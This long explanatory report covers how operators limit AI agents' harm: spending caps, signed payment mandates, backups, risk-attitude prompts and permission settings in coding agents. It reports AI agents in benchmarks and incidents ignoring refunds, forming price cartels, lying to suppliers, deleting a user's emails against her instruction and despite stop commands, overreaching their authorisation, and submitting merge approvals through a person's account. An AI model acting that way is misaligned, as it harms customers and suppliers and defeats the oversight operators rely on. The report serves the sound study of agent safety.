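A spending limit can apply to each payment, to a day's total or to particular merchants. A limit of $50 per payment does little by itself, since an agent making one such payment a minute would spend $72,000 in a day. A daily limit prevents this, but the whole amount could still go to a fraudulent shop unless the operator also restricts the agent to approved merchants.

Agents cost money to run even when they buy nothing. Firms commonly pay for a model by the amount of text it processes, so an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill. An operator can cap the monthly charge or stop tasks that run too long. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends such limits partly because attackers can send an agent work that exhausts its computing budget.

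For purchases, the payment system must also be able to check whether the agent had permission. Existing systems are built on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an attempt to replace that assumption with a signed record. More than 60 firms, including American Express and Mastercard, backed its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

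The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls each signed authorisation a mandate. One mandate covers what the agent may buy and a linked one covers the payment. If the user is present, they approve the exact basket and price. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the process works like this:

1. The user reviews a set of limits on a screen that runs without a language model, and signs them. In an example from *Agents of Commerce*, someone who wants running shoes when they go on sale sets a top price, size and colour. Zinc's *What is AP2* gives the example of $500 in total, for groceries only, valid for 30 days.
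2. The signed limits include the agent's own cryptographic key, so that other agents can't use them. The specification recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.
3. When the agent finds something to buy, the merchant sends a signed record of the basket. The agent signs its approval, which contains a digital fingerprint of that exact basket.
4. The merchant checks the basket against the user's limits. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment against them too, as does the card network where one is involved, before the agent receives anything the merchant can charge.
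5. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts, which either side can use as evidence in a dispute.

Ordinary code performs all of these checks. If a misleading web page leads the agent to try to buy a $900 pair of shoes, a signed limit of $150 still blocks the payment, but it would not block a poor-quality pair at $140.

The protocol also forbids an agent to use one advance authorisation for several purchases, but it makes the shopping agent responsible for following that rule. An operator that needs a firm daily spending limit should therefore also set one with its bank or card issuer. The receipts can show what the user authorised, but the specification leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others and so doesn't settle who bears the loss.

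### What a $500 daily cap covers

Suppose the lamp shop's agent also buys stock, and the bank refuses any payment that would take its spending above $500 a day. The agent starts ordering the wrong bulbs, and the owner notices after three days. The most the shop can have spent is

3 days × $500 per day = $1,500

The same calculation works for any daily cap if the owner knows when the cap resets. If a $500 cap resets at midnight and a fault runs from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday, the agent could spend $2,000, because the fault spans four calendar days. A $500 cap on any 24-hour period would limit the total to $1,500. Five agents with a $500 cap each could spend five times as much.

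The bank's spending limit would not stop the agent from deleting a customer's records or emailing other retailers to say that a supplier sells stolen goods, because neither action requires a payment.

| Fault | Who is harmed first | Effect of the $500 cap | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the wrong bulbs | The shop | Stops at $1,500 over three days | A lower cap or faster checks |
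| Deletes a customer's warranty records | The customer | None | Read-only access, or delayed deletion |
| Emails a false accusation about a supplier | The supplier | None | Permission to email only the customer who wrote in |
| Publishes the customer list | Every customer | None | No access to the full list, or a restricted network |
| Charges customers' saved cards twice | The customers | None, because the money comes in | A separate limit on charges |

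Spending limits mainly protect the operator's money. The cap doesn't cover everything the shop could lose, because the supplier might sue over the email and win far more than $1,500. Narrow credentials, sandboxes and reversible actions protect the operator, since the shop needs its records, but they also protect customers, suppliers and strangers.

An agent can cause harm even when little money is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing a news report, described an August 2026 case in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from the waiting list. The assistant couldn't reverse the change.

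Parkinson and colleagues propose that a firm could ration an agent's access the way it rations money. The agent starts with very little access and draws on a budget to hold more. More powerful permissions and repeated requests use up more of the budget, and the extra access ends when the budget runs out.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulation in which a planted instruction tells an agent to collect private code and publish it. Their budget still lets the agent hold access to eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each. A flat rule stops the publication by barring any agent that has read both private data and strangers' text from writing anything public. They note that the budget limits exposure rather than harm, since an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. They haven't yet tested the system with real agents.

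### Backups, staging copies and delayed deletion

An operator can make some of the damage an agent does temporary by keeping backups, which are separate copies of the data from earlier times. If the lamp shop backs up its records at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes them at 5 p.m., the owner can restore everything except the last 15 hours of changes. More frequent backups reduce the loss.

The owner also has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice a fault. If the agent corrupts the warranty records on Monday and nobody notices until Thursday, a shop that keeps only two days of backups has no good copy left. The agent's credentials also mustn't allow it to delete the backups, or one mistaken clean-up could remove both the originals and the copies.

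Delayed deletion also limits the damage an agent can do. When the agent deletes a record, the system hides it and erases it only after a set period, such as 30 days. Until then, the owner can easily restore the record, as long as the agent can't permanently erase hidden records itself. For logs, the Australian Signals Directorate goes further and recommends holding every deletion request until a person approves it.

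An agent with a staging copy makes its changes on a duplicate system first, and the operator checks the result before it reaches customers. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) tested a version of this for databases. When frontier models worked alone on live test databases, they caused 13 measured harms. Claude Fable 5.2, which tied for the top score, restarted the database in all five attempts at one task, violating an unstated rule, and broke the live database in three of those attempts.

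PostgresAI then replayed the changes through a system that tried each one on a copy and had a second model review the evidence. The system blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of 378 other changes. That is a strong result, but the company sells database tools and used the same changes to develop and test the system, so it may do less well on new ones.

Rehearsing an action on a copy can reveal only the problems that the copy and its checks cover. One model removed database indexes, which speed up searches, because the main server wasn't using them. A second server depended on them, but the checks covered only the main server and missed the problem. A copy of the lamp shop's website would show the owner a broken page, but not how a supplier would react to an accusation.

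None of these methods can recall a sent email or make a leaked address private again. A short delay before sending gives anyone watching the outbox time to stop an email. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that firms either withhold powers whose misuse nobody can undo or require approval each time the agent uses them.

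## Can written instructions make an agent more or less cautious?

Credentials and spending caps leave an agent many choices, which operators try to guide with written instructions. These go mainly in the system prompt, text that the agent software places before the user's messages each time it calls the model. The system prompt usually describes the agent's job, its tools and the conduct the operator expects. Vendors train their models to give it more weight than most other text, such as the contents of a web page.

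The lamp seller could put risk preferences into the prompt in several ways. "Ask before deleting anything" names an action and what the agent must do first. "Be careful with customers" leaves the agent to work out what careful means. "Maximise profit" and "move fast" also affect risk, though they don't mention it, because they give the agent a reason to ignore a refund request or skip a check.

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. Andon Labs tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its system prompt makes profit the primary goal and says the agent will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end.

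### What counts as a cautious choice

Suppose an agent can either take a sure gain of $100 or accept a gamble with a 99% chance of winning $120 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000. The expected value of the gamble is

0.99 × $120 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $118.80 − $10.00 = $108.80

A risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about expected value, takes the gamble because it is worth $8.80 more on average. A risk-averse one may take the $100 to avoid any chance of losing $1,000.

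Circumstances matter as well as temperament. A shop with $900 in the bank could go out of business after a single loss. A large retailer whose agents face the same choice 1,000 times would make about $108,800 from the gambles instead of $100,000, and would come out ahead about 99% of the time. The 99% figure assumes the losses are independent. If one flaw in a model can make hundreds of its bets fail on the same day, repetition gives much less protection.

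If a customer bears the $1,000 loss instead, the shop has a 99% chance of $120 and a 1% chance of nothing, and even a fairly timid owner might take that gamble.

An agent told to "be cautious" could still choose either the gamble or the $100, because people dislike risk for different reasons. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish three. Some people dislike not knowing the odds, and would have no special objection to this gamble if the 1% figure is reliable. Some ignore very unlikely outcomes, and would gamble if they treat 1% as negligible. Others care more about avoiding the worst result than about getting the best one, and would take the $100. The instruction fits all three attitudes, though an owner who writes it probably has the last in mind.

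People aren't consistent either. In a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices involve swapping an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people refuse the swap when it means giving up a certain $1 million but accept it when neither option is certain, and no expected-utility formula can produce both answers.

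### Whose attitude should the agent follow?

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare agents with people who act for others. A personal assistant and a client can agree on how much risk the assistant should take, while a lawyer has to follow professional standards whatever the client wants. The suitable arrangement depends on the stakes, whether everyone entered it freely, and how it affects outsiders. By that reasoning, the lamp shop's agent could copy the owner's attitude to risk when choosing a packaging supplier, but not when deciding whether to warn customers about an overheating lamp.

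Clatterbuck and colleagues consider three ways to match an agent to its user's attitude to risk. The agent could imitate the user's past behaviour, follow a written description of that attitude, or use a model fitted to the user's choices between options. All three need good information about the user, which is hard to get. People's answers to hypothetical questions don't predict their real choices, and different ways of measuring risk attitude give inconsistent results. As a starting point, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest sorting users into general risk classes.

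Developers have their own reasons to limit recklessness, since a reckless agent can expose them to lawsuits, damage their reputation and make them morally responsible for harm. Agents may also create a "responsibility gap", in which an agent does harm and nobody can be held accountable. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore discuss whether developers should make agents risk-averse by default, and what developers owe to society as well as to users.

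This is a philosophical argument about how agents should act, not an experiment. The case for copying the user's risk tolerance is strongest when the user bears the losses and weaker when a stranger does, because the stranger never agreed to the risk. Leaving the decision to developers doesn't fully solve this problem, because a developer protecting its reputation will worry most about harms that people can trace to its product.

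### Moving a model's risk attitude with a prompt

Later experiments tested how well written descriptions work. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open models a 13-question test that financial planners use. One question gives a game show contestant choices ranging from $1,000 in cash to a 5% chance of $100,000. They asked the questions in a neutral, aggressive or cautious tone, with five wordings of each, and averaged 20 sets of answers. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

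| Model | Neutral score | Change with aggressive prompt | Change with cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | +21.9 | −6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | +16.5 | −11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | +11.2 | −9.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | +6.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 27.8 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | +3.4 | −6.4 |

Every model's score moved in the requested direction. The two "Instruct" models, which their makers had trained further to follow instructions, showed the largest differences between aggressive and cautious prompts. In five of the six models, the aggressive prompt had a bigger effect than the cautious one. This is only weak evidence that prompts can more easily make models bold than cautious. Each question is worth at least one point, so a score in the twenties has limited room to fall.

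Wang and colleagues conclude that a prompt can make a model more or less willing to take risks but can't set its risk tolerance precisely. Further training on example choices was the most stable way to match a chosen risk attitude, but an operator that buys a finished agent usually can't do that training. The models they tested are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and answering a question about a game show is very different from deciding whether to delete a file.

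### Agents told to make money

The vending machine tests are closer to real work. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 in total across six Arena runs. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still finished ahead. At one point Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and computing costs by leaving refund emails unanswered, since it saw no clear penalty.

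Competitors and suppliers fared badly too. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic reports that the model also broke 11 truces with rivals. In an earlier run that Futurism described, a Claude model steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

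Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but it still lied to suppliers. In one case it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly those amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

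The agents didn't need to do any of this to make money. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance in the solo version, $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, and it lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. So when an operator tells an agent to "maximise profit", the vendor's training largely determines which methods the agent treats as acceptable. Switching to a new version of the model may therefore change the risks to the operator's customers and suppliers, even if the prompt stays the same.

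The models sometimes recognised that they were in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, though with so few runs the gap could be chance. Suspecting a simulation can also make a model timid. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5.2 recognised the test, bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. It is therefore hard to infer how these models would treat real customers.

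These runs can't show how much the wording mattered, because every model had the same goal. Researchers have varied the wording in simulated markets where agents set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by the economists Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, who compared a prompt that stressed long-run profit with one that mentioned that lower prices can sell more units. Neither prompt asked for collusion, but both led to prices above the competitive level, at which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone. Prices were much higher with the prompt that stressed long-run profit, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. Agents given that prompt already understood that cutting prices would raise sales, so ignorance of this doesn't explain their higher prices.

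A firm can also end up with such a prompt unintentionally. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) repeatedly revised agents' prompts to increase profit. The agents' pricing became steadier, and their individual profits moved closer to the monopoly level.

Asking for restraint can backfire. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports these averages from one simulated market:

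| Condition | Average price |
|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.473 |
| "Maximise profit" | $1.669 |
| "Maximise profit", plus a warning that behaviour will be monitored | $1.619 |
| "Maximise profit and avoid collusion" | $1.900 |
| Monopoly benchmark | $1.925 |

The warning about monitoring removed only about a quarter of the excess over the competitive price. The instruction to avoid collusion raised the price nearly to the monopoly level, although results varied a lot under that prompt. Even so, the sellers made less profit than with the plain profit prompt. A firm's prompt could therefore mislead a regulator who reads it for evidence of the firm's intentions, since the prompt that looked most law-abiding here went with higher prices for customers.

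Prohibitions sometimes help. TechRepublic describes a test called the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to use coercion reduced the worst escalation in every model tested.

In a test with real money, one model did almost nothing when told to make a profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business. It spent $65 per business on advertising and sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales between them and lost about $203 each. Spending little was a good way to limit losses over such a short period, but a firm that wrote "maximise profit" to get a bolder agent would not have got one from Astra.

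### Instructions as limits

An operator can also write a limit into an instruction, such as "wait for my approval". On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her real email account. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

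The agent started deleting emails anyway and kept going when Yue told it to stop from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was running on. The same routine had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. The real inbox probably filled the model's working memory, causing the software to condense the earlier text and lose the instruction. The agent later wrote that it remembered the rule and had violated it, but Yue's question had just reminded it of the rule, so its answer doesn't show that the rule was in the text it received while it was deleting emails.

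Yan (2026) uses the case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to illustrate that a person may step in too late once the agent has started. But a single case can't show how often agents exceed their instructions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured agents' overreach in a sandbox. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, developed 286 tasks from 44 real cases. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would go beyond the instruction. In one task, an agent may consult a forum about a programming error but has no permission to post there from the user's account.

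The sandbox left the unauthorised action technically possible, but the agent could always finish the task without it. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any proposal outside the task. Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs.

| Runs compared | Share with overreach |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
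| Low effort / high effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure / planted malicious instructions | 23.5% / 17.6% |
| Overreach would do direct harm / would not | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's software, overreached in 10.5% of runs. The worst, GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same software, overreached in 26.6%. Agents that completed the task overreached about as often as agents overall. The prospect of direct harm did not restrain them much, and the difference between 17.9% and 20.8% could be chance. These results give operators little reason to hope that an agent will automatically take more care when the stakes are high.

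The agents that asked first may have overreached less because they were already more careful. The link remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, software, effort and type of task, but only an experiment that required agents to ask could show that asking was the cause. The simulated user also gave the right answer every time, which a busy employee won't do.

The researchers built the tasks behind the 19.2% figure from known failures, and each task put the agent under some pressure to overreach, so the figure doesn't show how often agents exceed their authority in everyday tasks. It may also miss some overreach, because the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance. The tasks also had a five-minute deadline. In a task that runs for hours, the agent has more chances to overreach, and the software is more likely to condense earlier instructions.

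*SNARE* (2026), a separate benchmark of programming agents, found overreach in 19.51% of harmless tasks. The two figures are probably close by coincidence, since both depend on how tempting the researchers made the tasks.

In many of these tasks, the agent had to work out the limits from the request. Spelling them out can help a great deal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt contained a section stating what the user had agreed to. Claude Code overreached 17.1% of the time without the section and never with it. The figures and significance test are consistent with 13 failures in 76 pairs, and with a sample that small, the true rate with the section could still be as high as about 4%.

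Every model that Qu and colleagues tested in more than one agent product overreached more when the consent section was missing, by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. They regard this partly as a problem for researchers, who can't test whether an agent infers the limits if the prompt lists them. The result is good news for operators, although few users list every limit. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a general clean-up of a folder, and the agent also deletes the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

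In that study, the software around the model affected overreach even more than the written limits did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, overreach ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the agent product. OpenHands, which stopped to ask before continuing, had the lowest rates. But when Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of agent software, including OpenHands, the results differed by less than two percentage points, so OpenHands' advantage probably depends on how researchers set it up.

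### Which direction is more reliable?

Written instructions convey an operator's risk tolerance only roughly, and it is safer to rely on them to make an agent bolder than to restrain it. This is mainly because an agent does less harm when it fails to follow the first kind of instruction. Suppose an instruction applies 1,000 times and the agent follows it 99% of the time. If the instruction is "refund small amounts without asking", ten customers wait a little longer. If it is "never delete a customer's records without asking", the agent deletes records without permission ten times.

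An operator who tells an agent to be bold can't count on getting the kind of boldness they intended. The operator may want quicker decisions and better bargaining, but the vending machine agents also left refunds unpaid and made up quotes. Those methods cost the operator nothing at first, so they may take longer to notice than a bad purchase.

Specific limits seem to work better than general appeals to good conduct. An agent can check its next action against "delete only the files in the temporary folder", but to follow "avoid collusion" it has to decide which prices count as collusion. A limit is also safer in the system prompt than in the conversation, because the software normally resends the system prompt in full at each step and may condense the conversation. If even one failure in 1,000 would be too many, the owner needs a limit that software enforces, such as a login that can't delete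 anything.

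## Which settings do operators choose in practice?

Most of the evidence about operators' choices concerns programming agents, and much of it concerns Claude Code. It comes from Anthropic's counts of which approval modes people use, outsiders' collections of settings files that some developers publish, and surveys of developers. All three sources suggest that many users let agents run powerful commands without asking for approval, or approve requests without reading them closely. It is much less clear whether their firms chose this.

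### Claude Code's usage records

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so users had to change a setting to run it with full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

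Anthropic interprets the rise as a steady build-up of trust. That is plausible, but the heaviest users may have been readier to skip approvals from the start. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Comparing these users with beginners can't distinguish between the two explanations.

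Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.) They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. The most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. Users wanted to add missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also can't interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes a file in under a second.

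Anthropic later published these figures on Claude Code settings as of June 2026:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% |
| Users who have ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Active command-line users who have written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% |

The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once for a harmless command, so it is a poor measure of how much risk users accept. The 25% is a better measure, although it counts sessions rather than people, and heavy users contribute more sessions.

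Many of the allow rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. If these are shares of all active users, about 48% of active users had a rule that let the agent run practically anything, and they made up almost everyone who wrote a rule. If they are shares of only the users who wrote rules, the figure is about 24% of active users. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

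In a sandbox that holds only copies and has no internet access, bypass mode is safer than approving commands by hand on a laptop that is logged in to a firm's live systems. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the bypass sessions ran in isolation. Its engineers have described sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, so probably not all of those users set one up.

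The figures also leave out non-interactive use, such as scripts and scheduled jobs, which makes up a substantial share of activity according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 interactive sessions. In those sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, such as which commands to run. Each user message set off about ten actions on average. An approval mode governs those actions, so it controls the part of the work where users make the smaller share of decisions.

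Anthropic published the June figures in its announcement that automated review would become the default. The company had a reason to publish them, since they support its argument that few people were using manual approval as intended, but they also reflect poorly on the permission system it had been selling. Since the August change, people who never change their settings get automated review, which suspends the broadest allow rules. The June figures show how people behaved when the default was to ask for approval, and today's numbers are probably quite different.

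### Settings files on GitHub

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects and tallied the actions each one let the agent take without asking for permission.

| What the file contains | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Permission to use `find`, which searches for files | 29.0% |
| Permission to delete any file with `rm` | 22.2% |
| Permission to contact any web address with `curl` | 21.3% |
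| Permission to send code changes to GitHub with `git push` | 19.7% |
| Permission to run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Permission to start a shell that can run any command | 2.6% |
| At least one deny rule | 1.1% |

Some of these people probably didn't know what they had allowed. `find` has an option that runs another command on every file it finds, including a command that deletes the file, though its name sounds harmless. UpGuard explains that the rules Claude Code offers to save can also cover a command with any arguments, so a developer who wants to stop being asked about one web address may end up allowing all of them.

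UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), claims more than the data support. The title refers to developers, but UpGuard counted published files, and one developer can publish several. Permission to delete files is serious, but it isn't unrestricted access to the computer. The release also advertises UpGuard's product for finding risky configurations.

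The sample is also unusual because developers normally keep this type of file out of shared projects. Those who published it may be less careful than average, or may be working on hobby projects with little at stake. The 1.1% figure for deny rules probably understates how many people have them, because UpGuard checked only each project's local file, and Claude Code also reads deny rules from the user's general settings and the firm's central settings.

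Anthropic's figures for broad rules are higher than UpGuard's, which is roughly what one would expect, because Anthropic counted users, who may each have many projects, and did so several months later. The two companies have different products to sell and used different data, but both found that broad permissions were common.

Deny rules are rare, but many developers write their limits as instructions instead. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which hold a project's standing instructions for Claude Code, and compared their security rules with the product's built-in controls. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close a match Yan required. The rest depend on the model to interpret and follow them. The search missed about a third of the eligible rules, so the percentages apply only to those it found. Developers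 get no feedback on whether software will enforce a rule they write, so some may wrongly believe it will.

### What developers report

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They recruited through social media and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents came from 25 countries, though 64% lived in the United States, and 79% used Claude Code.

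In this survey, 63% of respondents said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, 53% restricted what the agent could access, and only 20% logged or audited its actions. Yet 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. A user who approves prompts without reading them has in effect chosen a looser setting than the software displays, although a closer look might not catch a dangerous action.

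Some approvals without close review are reasonable because the action is familiar or harmless. Comparing developers by how carefully they review code is one way to test whether this explains the pattern. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to approve actions without close review (61% against 67%). Reviewing the code can't make up for a careless approval, because a command that copies customer records to another server may leave no trace in the finished program.

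Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy tightened other controls to compensate. Respondents rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). They also reported how often they approved each of the seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type, respondents who gave more autonomy also approved actions less carefully, with weak to moderate correlations of 0.16 to 0.43. Autonomy ratings had no significant link with the use of ten safeguards in any of the 110 combinations, though a survey of 203 respondents could have missed weak links.

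The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. This is worrying because failures in these systems can cause physical, medical or operational harm, and the people hurt could easily be outsiders. However, respondents classified their own work as safety-critical or not, and the difference may exist only because this group included heavier users of agents.

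Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The odds of often approving without close review were still 2.8 times as high among developers who were aware, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 5.8. The survey can't show which came first, and some developers may know about an incident because their own quick approval caused it.

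These are people's own accounts of their behaviour over roughly the past month, from a sample that isn't random. The researchers also discarded many of the original 583 responses, including 251 that people had completed implausibly fast. The main results pointed in the same direction among both the social media and Prolific respondents, which is some reassurance.

### Personal habit or company policy?

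The survey's most suggestive result for firms is about where differences in autonomy come from. Wu and colleagues treated each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

Differences in how much autonomy developers give across all activities explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings. Differences in how much autonomy each activity receives across all developers explained 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and the particular ways in which each developer treats different activities.

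Wu and colleagues suggest that developers' settings may depend more on habit and convenience than on the stakes of each task, and they advise teams to agree on permissions together. But the survey doesn't separate developers' choices from their employers'. If 200 firms each imposed one setting on all their developers, half of them strict and half loose, a survey of one developer from each firm would find large differences between developers, although none of them had chosen their own setting.

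The 27.6% therefore reflects differences in employers' rules, the products people use, the kinds of project they work on and how they interpret a five-point scale, as well as differences in temperament. About a third of the respondents were freelance or independent developers, for whom personal habit and company policy are much the same.

A better test compares people who share an employer. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft about where they did and didn't want AI involved in their work, then placed each answer on a five-level scale from no AI to full automation. In 74% of answers, AI could at most produce work that took effect after the developer signed off. In the other 26%, AI could proceed without needing approval.

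The type of work, people's views of their tasks, and measured traits such as experience together explained only 7% of the variation in how much autonomy people accepted. Adding each person's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy to the statistical model raised the figure to 49%. A large part of the variation therefore came from differences between individuals, and because they all worked at one company, differences between employers can't explain it. People with a greater tolerance for risk tended to accept more autonomy, as did people with more AI experience. An increase of one standard deviation in risk tolerance was associated with about 41% higher odds of letting AI act without a required sign-off.

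This supports the idea that personal attitudes matter, but Choudhuri and colleagues measured what developers wanted, not how they had configured an agent. Teams within Microsoft may also have their own rules. Only 15% of the developers who received the survey responded, and the researchers dropped many of those responses because the written answers had too little content. Two of the five authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI programming tools.

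Some firms take the choice away from individuals. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through its central settings, partly to stop relying on allow rules that people had written by hand. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. Vendors pick customer stories that flatter their products, so these examples show that firms can set a common policy, not that most do.

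The software also limits who can choose a permissive mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a shared project's settings can't put everyone who opens it into bypass mode; if they specify that mode, the session starts in Manual mode instead. Only an individual user or whoever controls the firm's settings can turn on bypass mode, and users can do so without approval unless an administrator has disabled it.

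People can also work around a company's rule, perhaps without intending to. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech startup whose repository required an approval before certain code changes could be merged into the main version. On 71 merges, an agent had submitted that approval through a person's account, which an auditor who looked only at the firm's strict settings would have missed. GitHub recorded the approval exactly as it would have recorded the person's own click. Someone may have read the change and told the agent to approve it, but the records don't show whether anyone did.

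The choice of product also affects an agent's permissions, even when nobody thinks of it as a decision about risk. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven programming agents, finds that OpenCode allows nearly everything inside the project by default. It asks before reaching outside the project, reading files that often hold passwords, or continuing when it seems stuck in a loop, and it has no sandbox enforced by the operating system. But its "always allow" button creates fairly narrow rules, so approving a `git commit` allows later commits but not every `git` command. Two developers with the same habits could end up with very different permissions because similar buttons create different rules in different products.

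Personal habit probably explains many of the differences between programmers' settings, but only within the range that the firm and the product allow. None of these sources compares actual settings across employers, so they can't show how often firms allow a wide range.

### Agents outside software development

In customer service or finance, the person using the agent often can't change its settings. A customer who chats with an airline's agent, for example, doesn't see an approval mode. The firm's developers decide which systems the agent can reach and when a person must step in, so these settings are much closer to company policy.

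Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in live or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). The agents worked in 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and nearly half took fewer than five.

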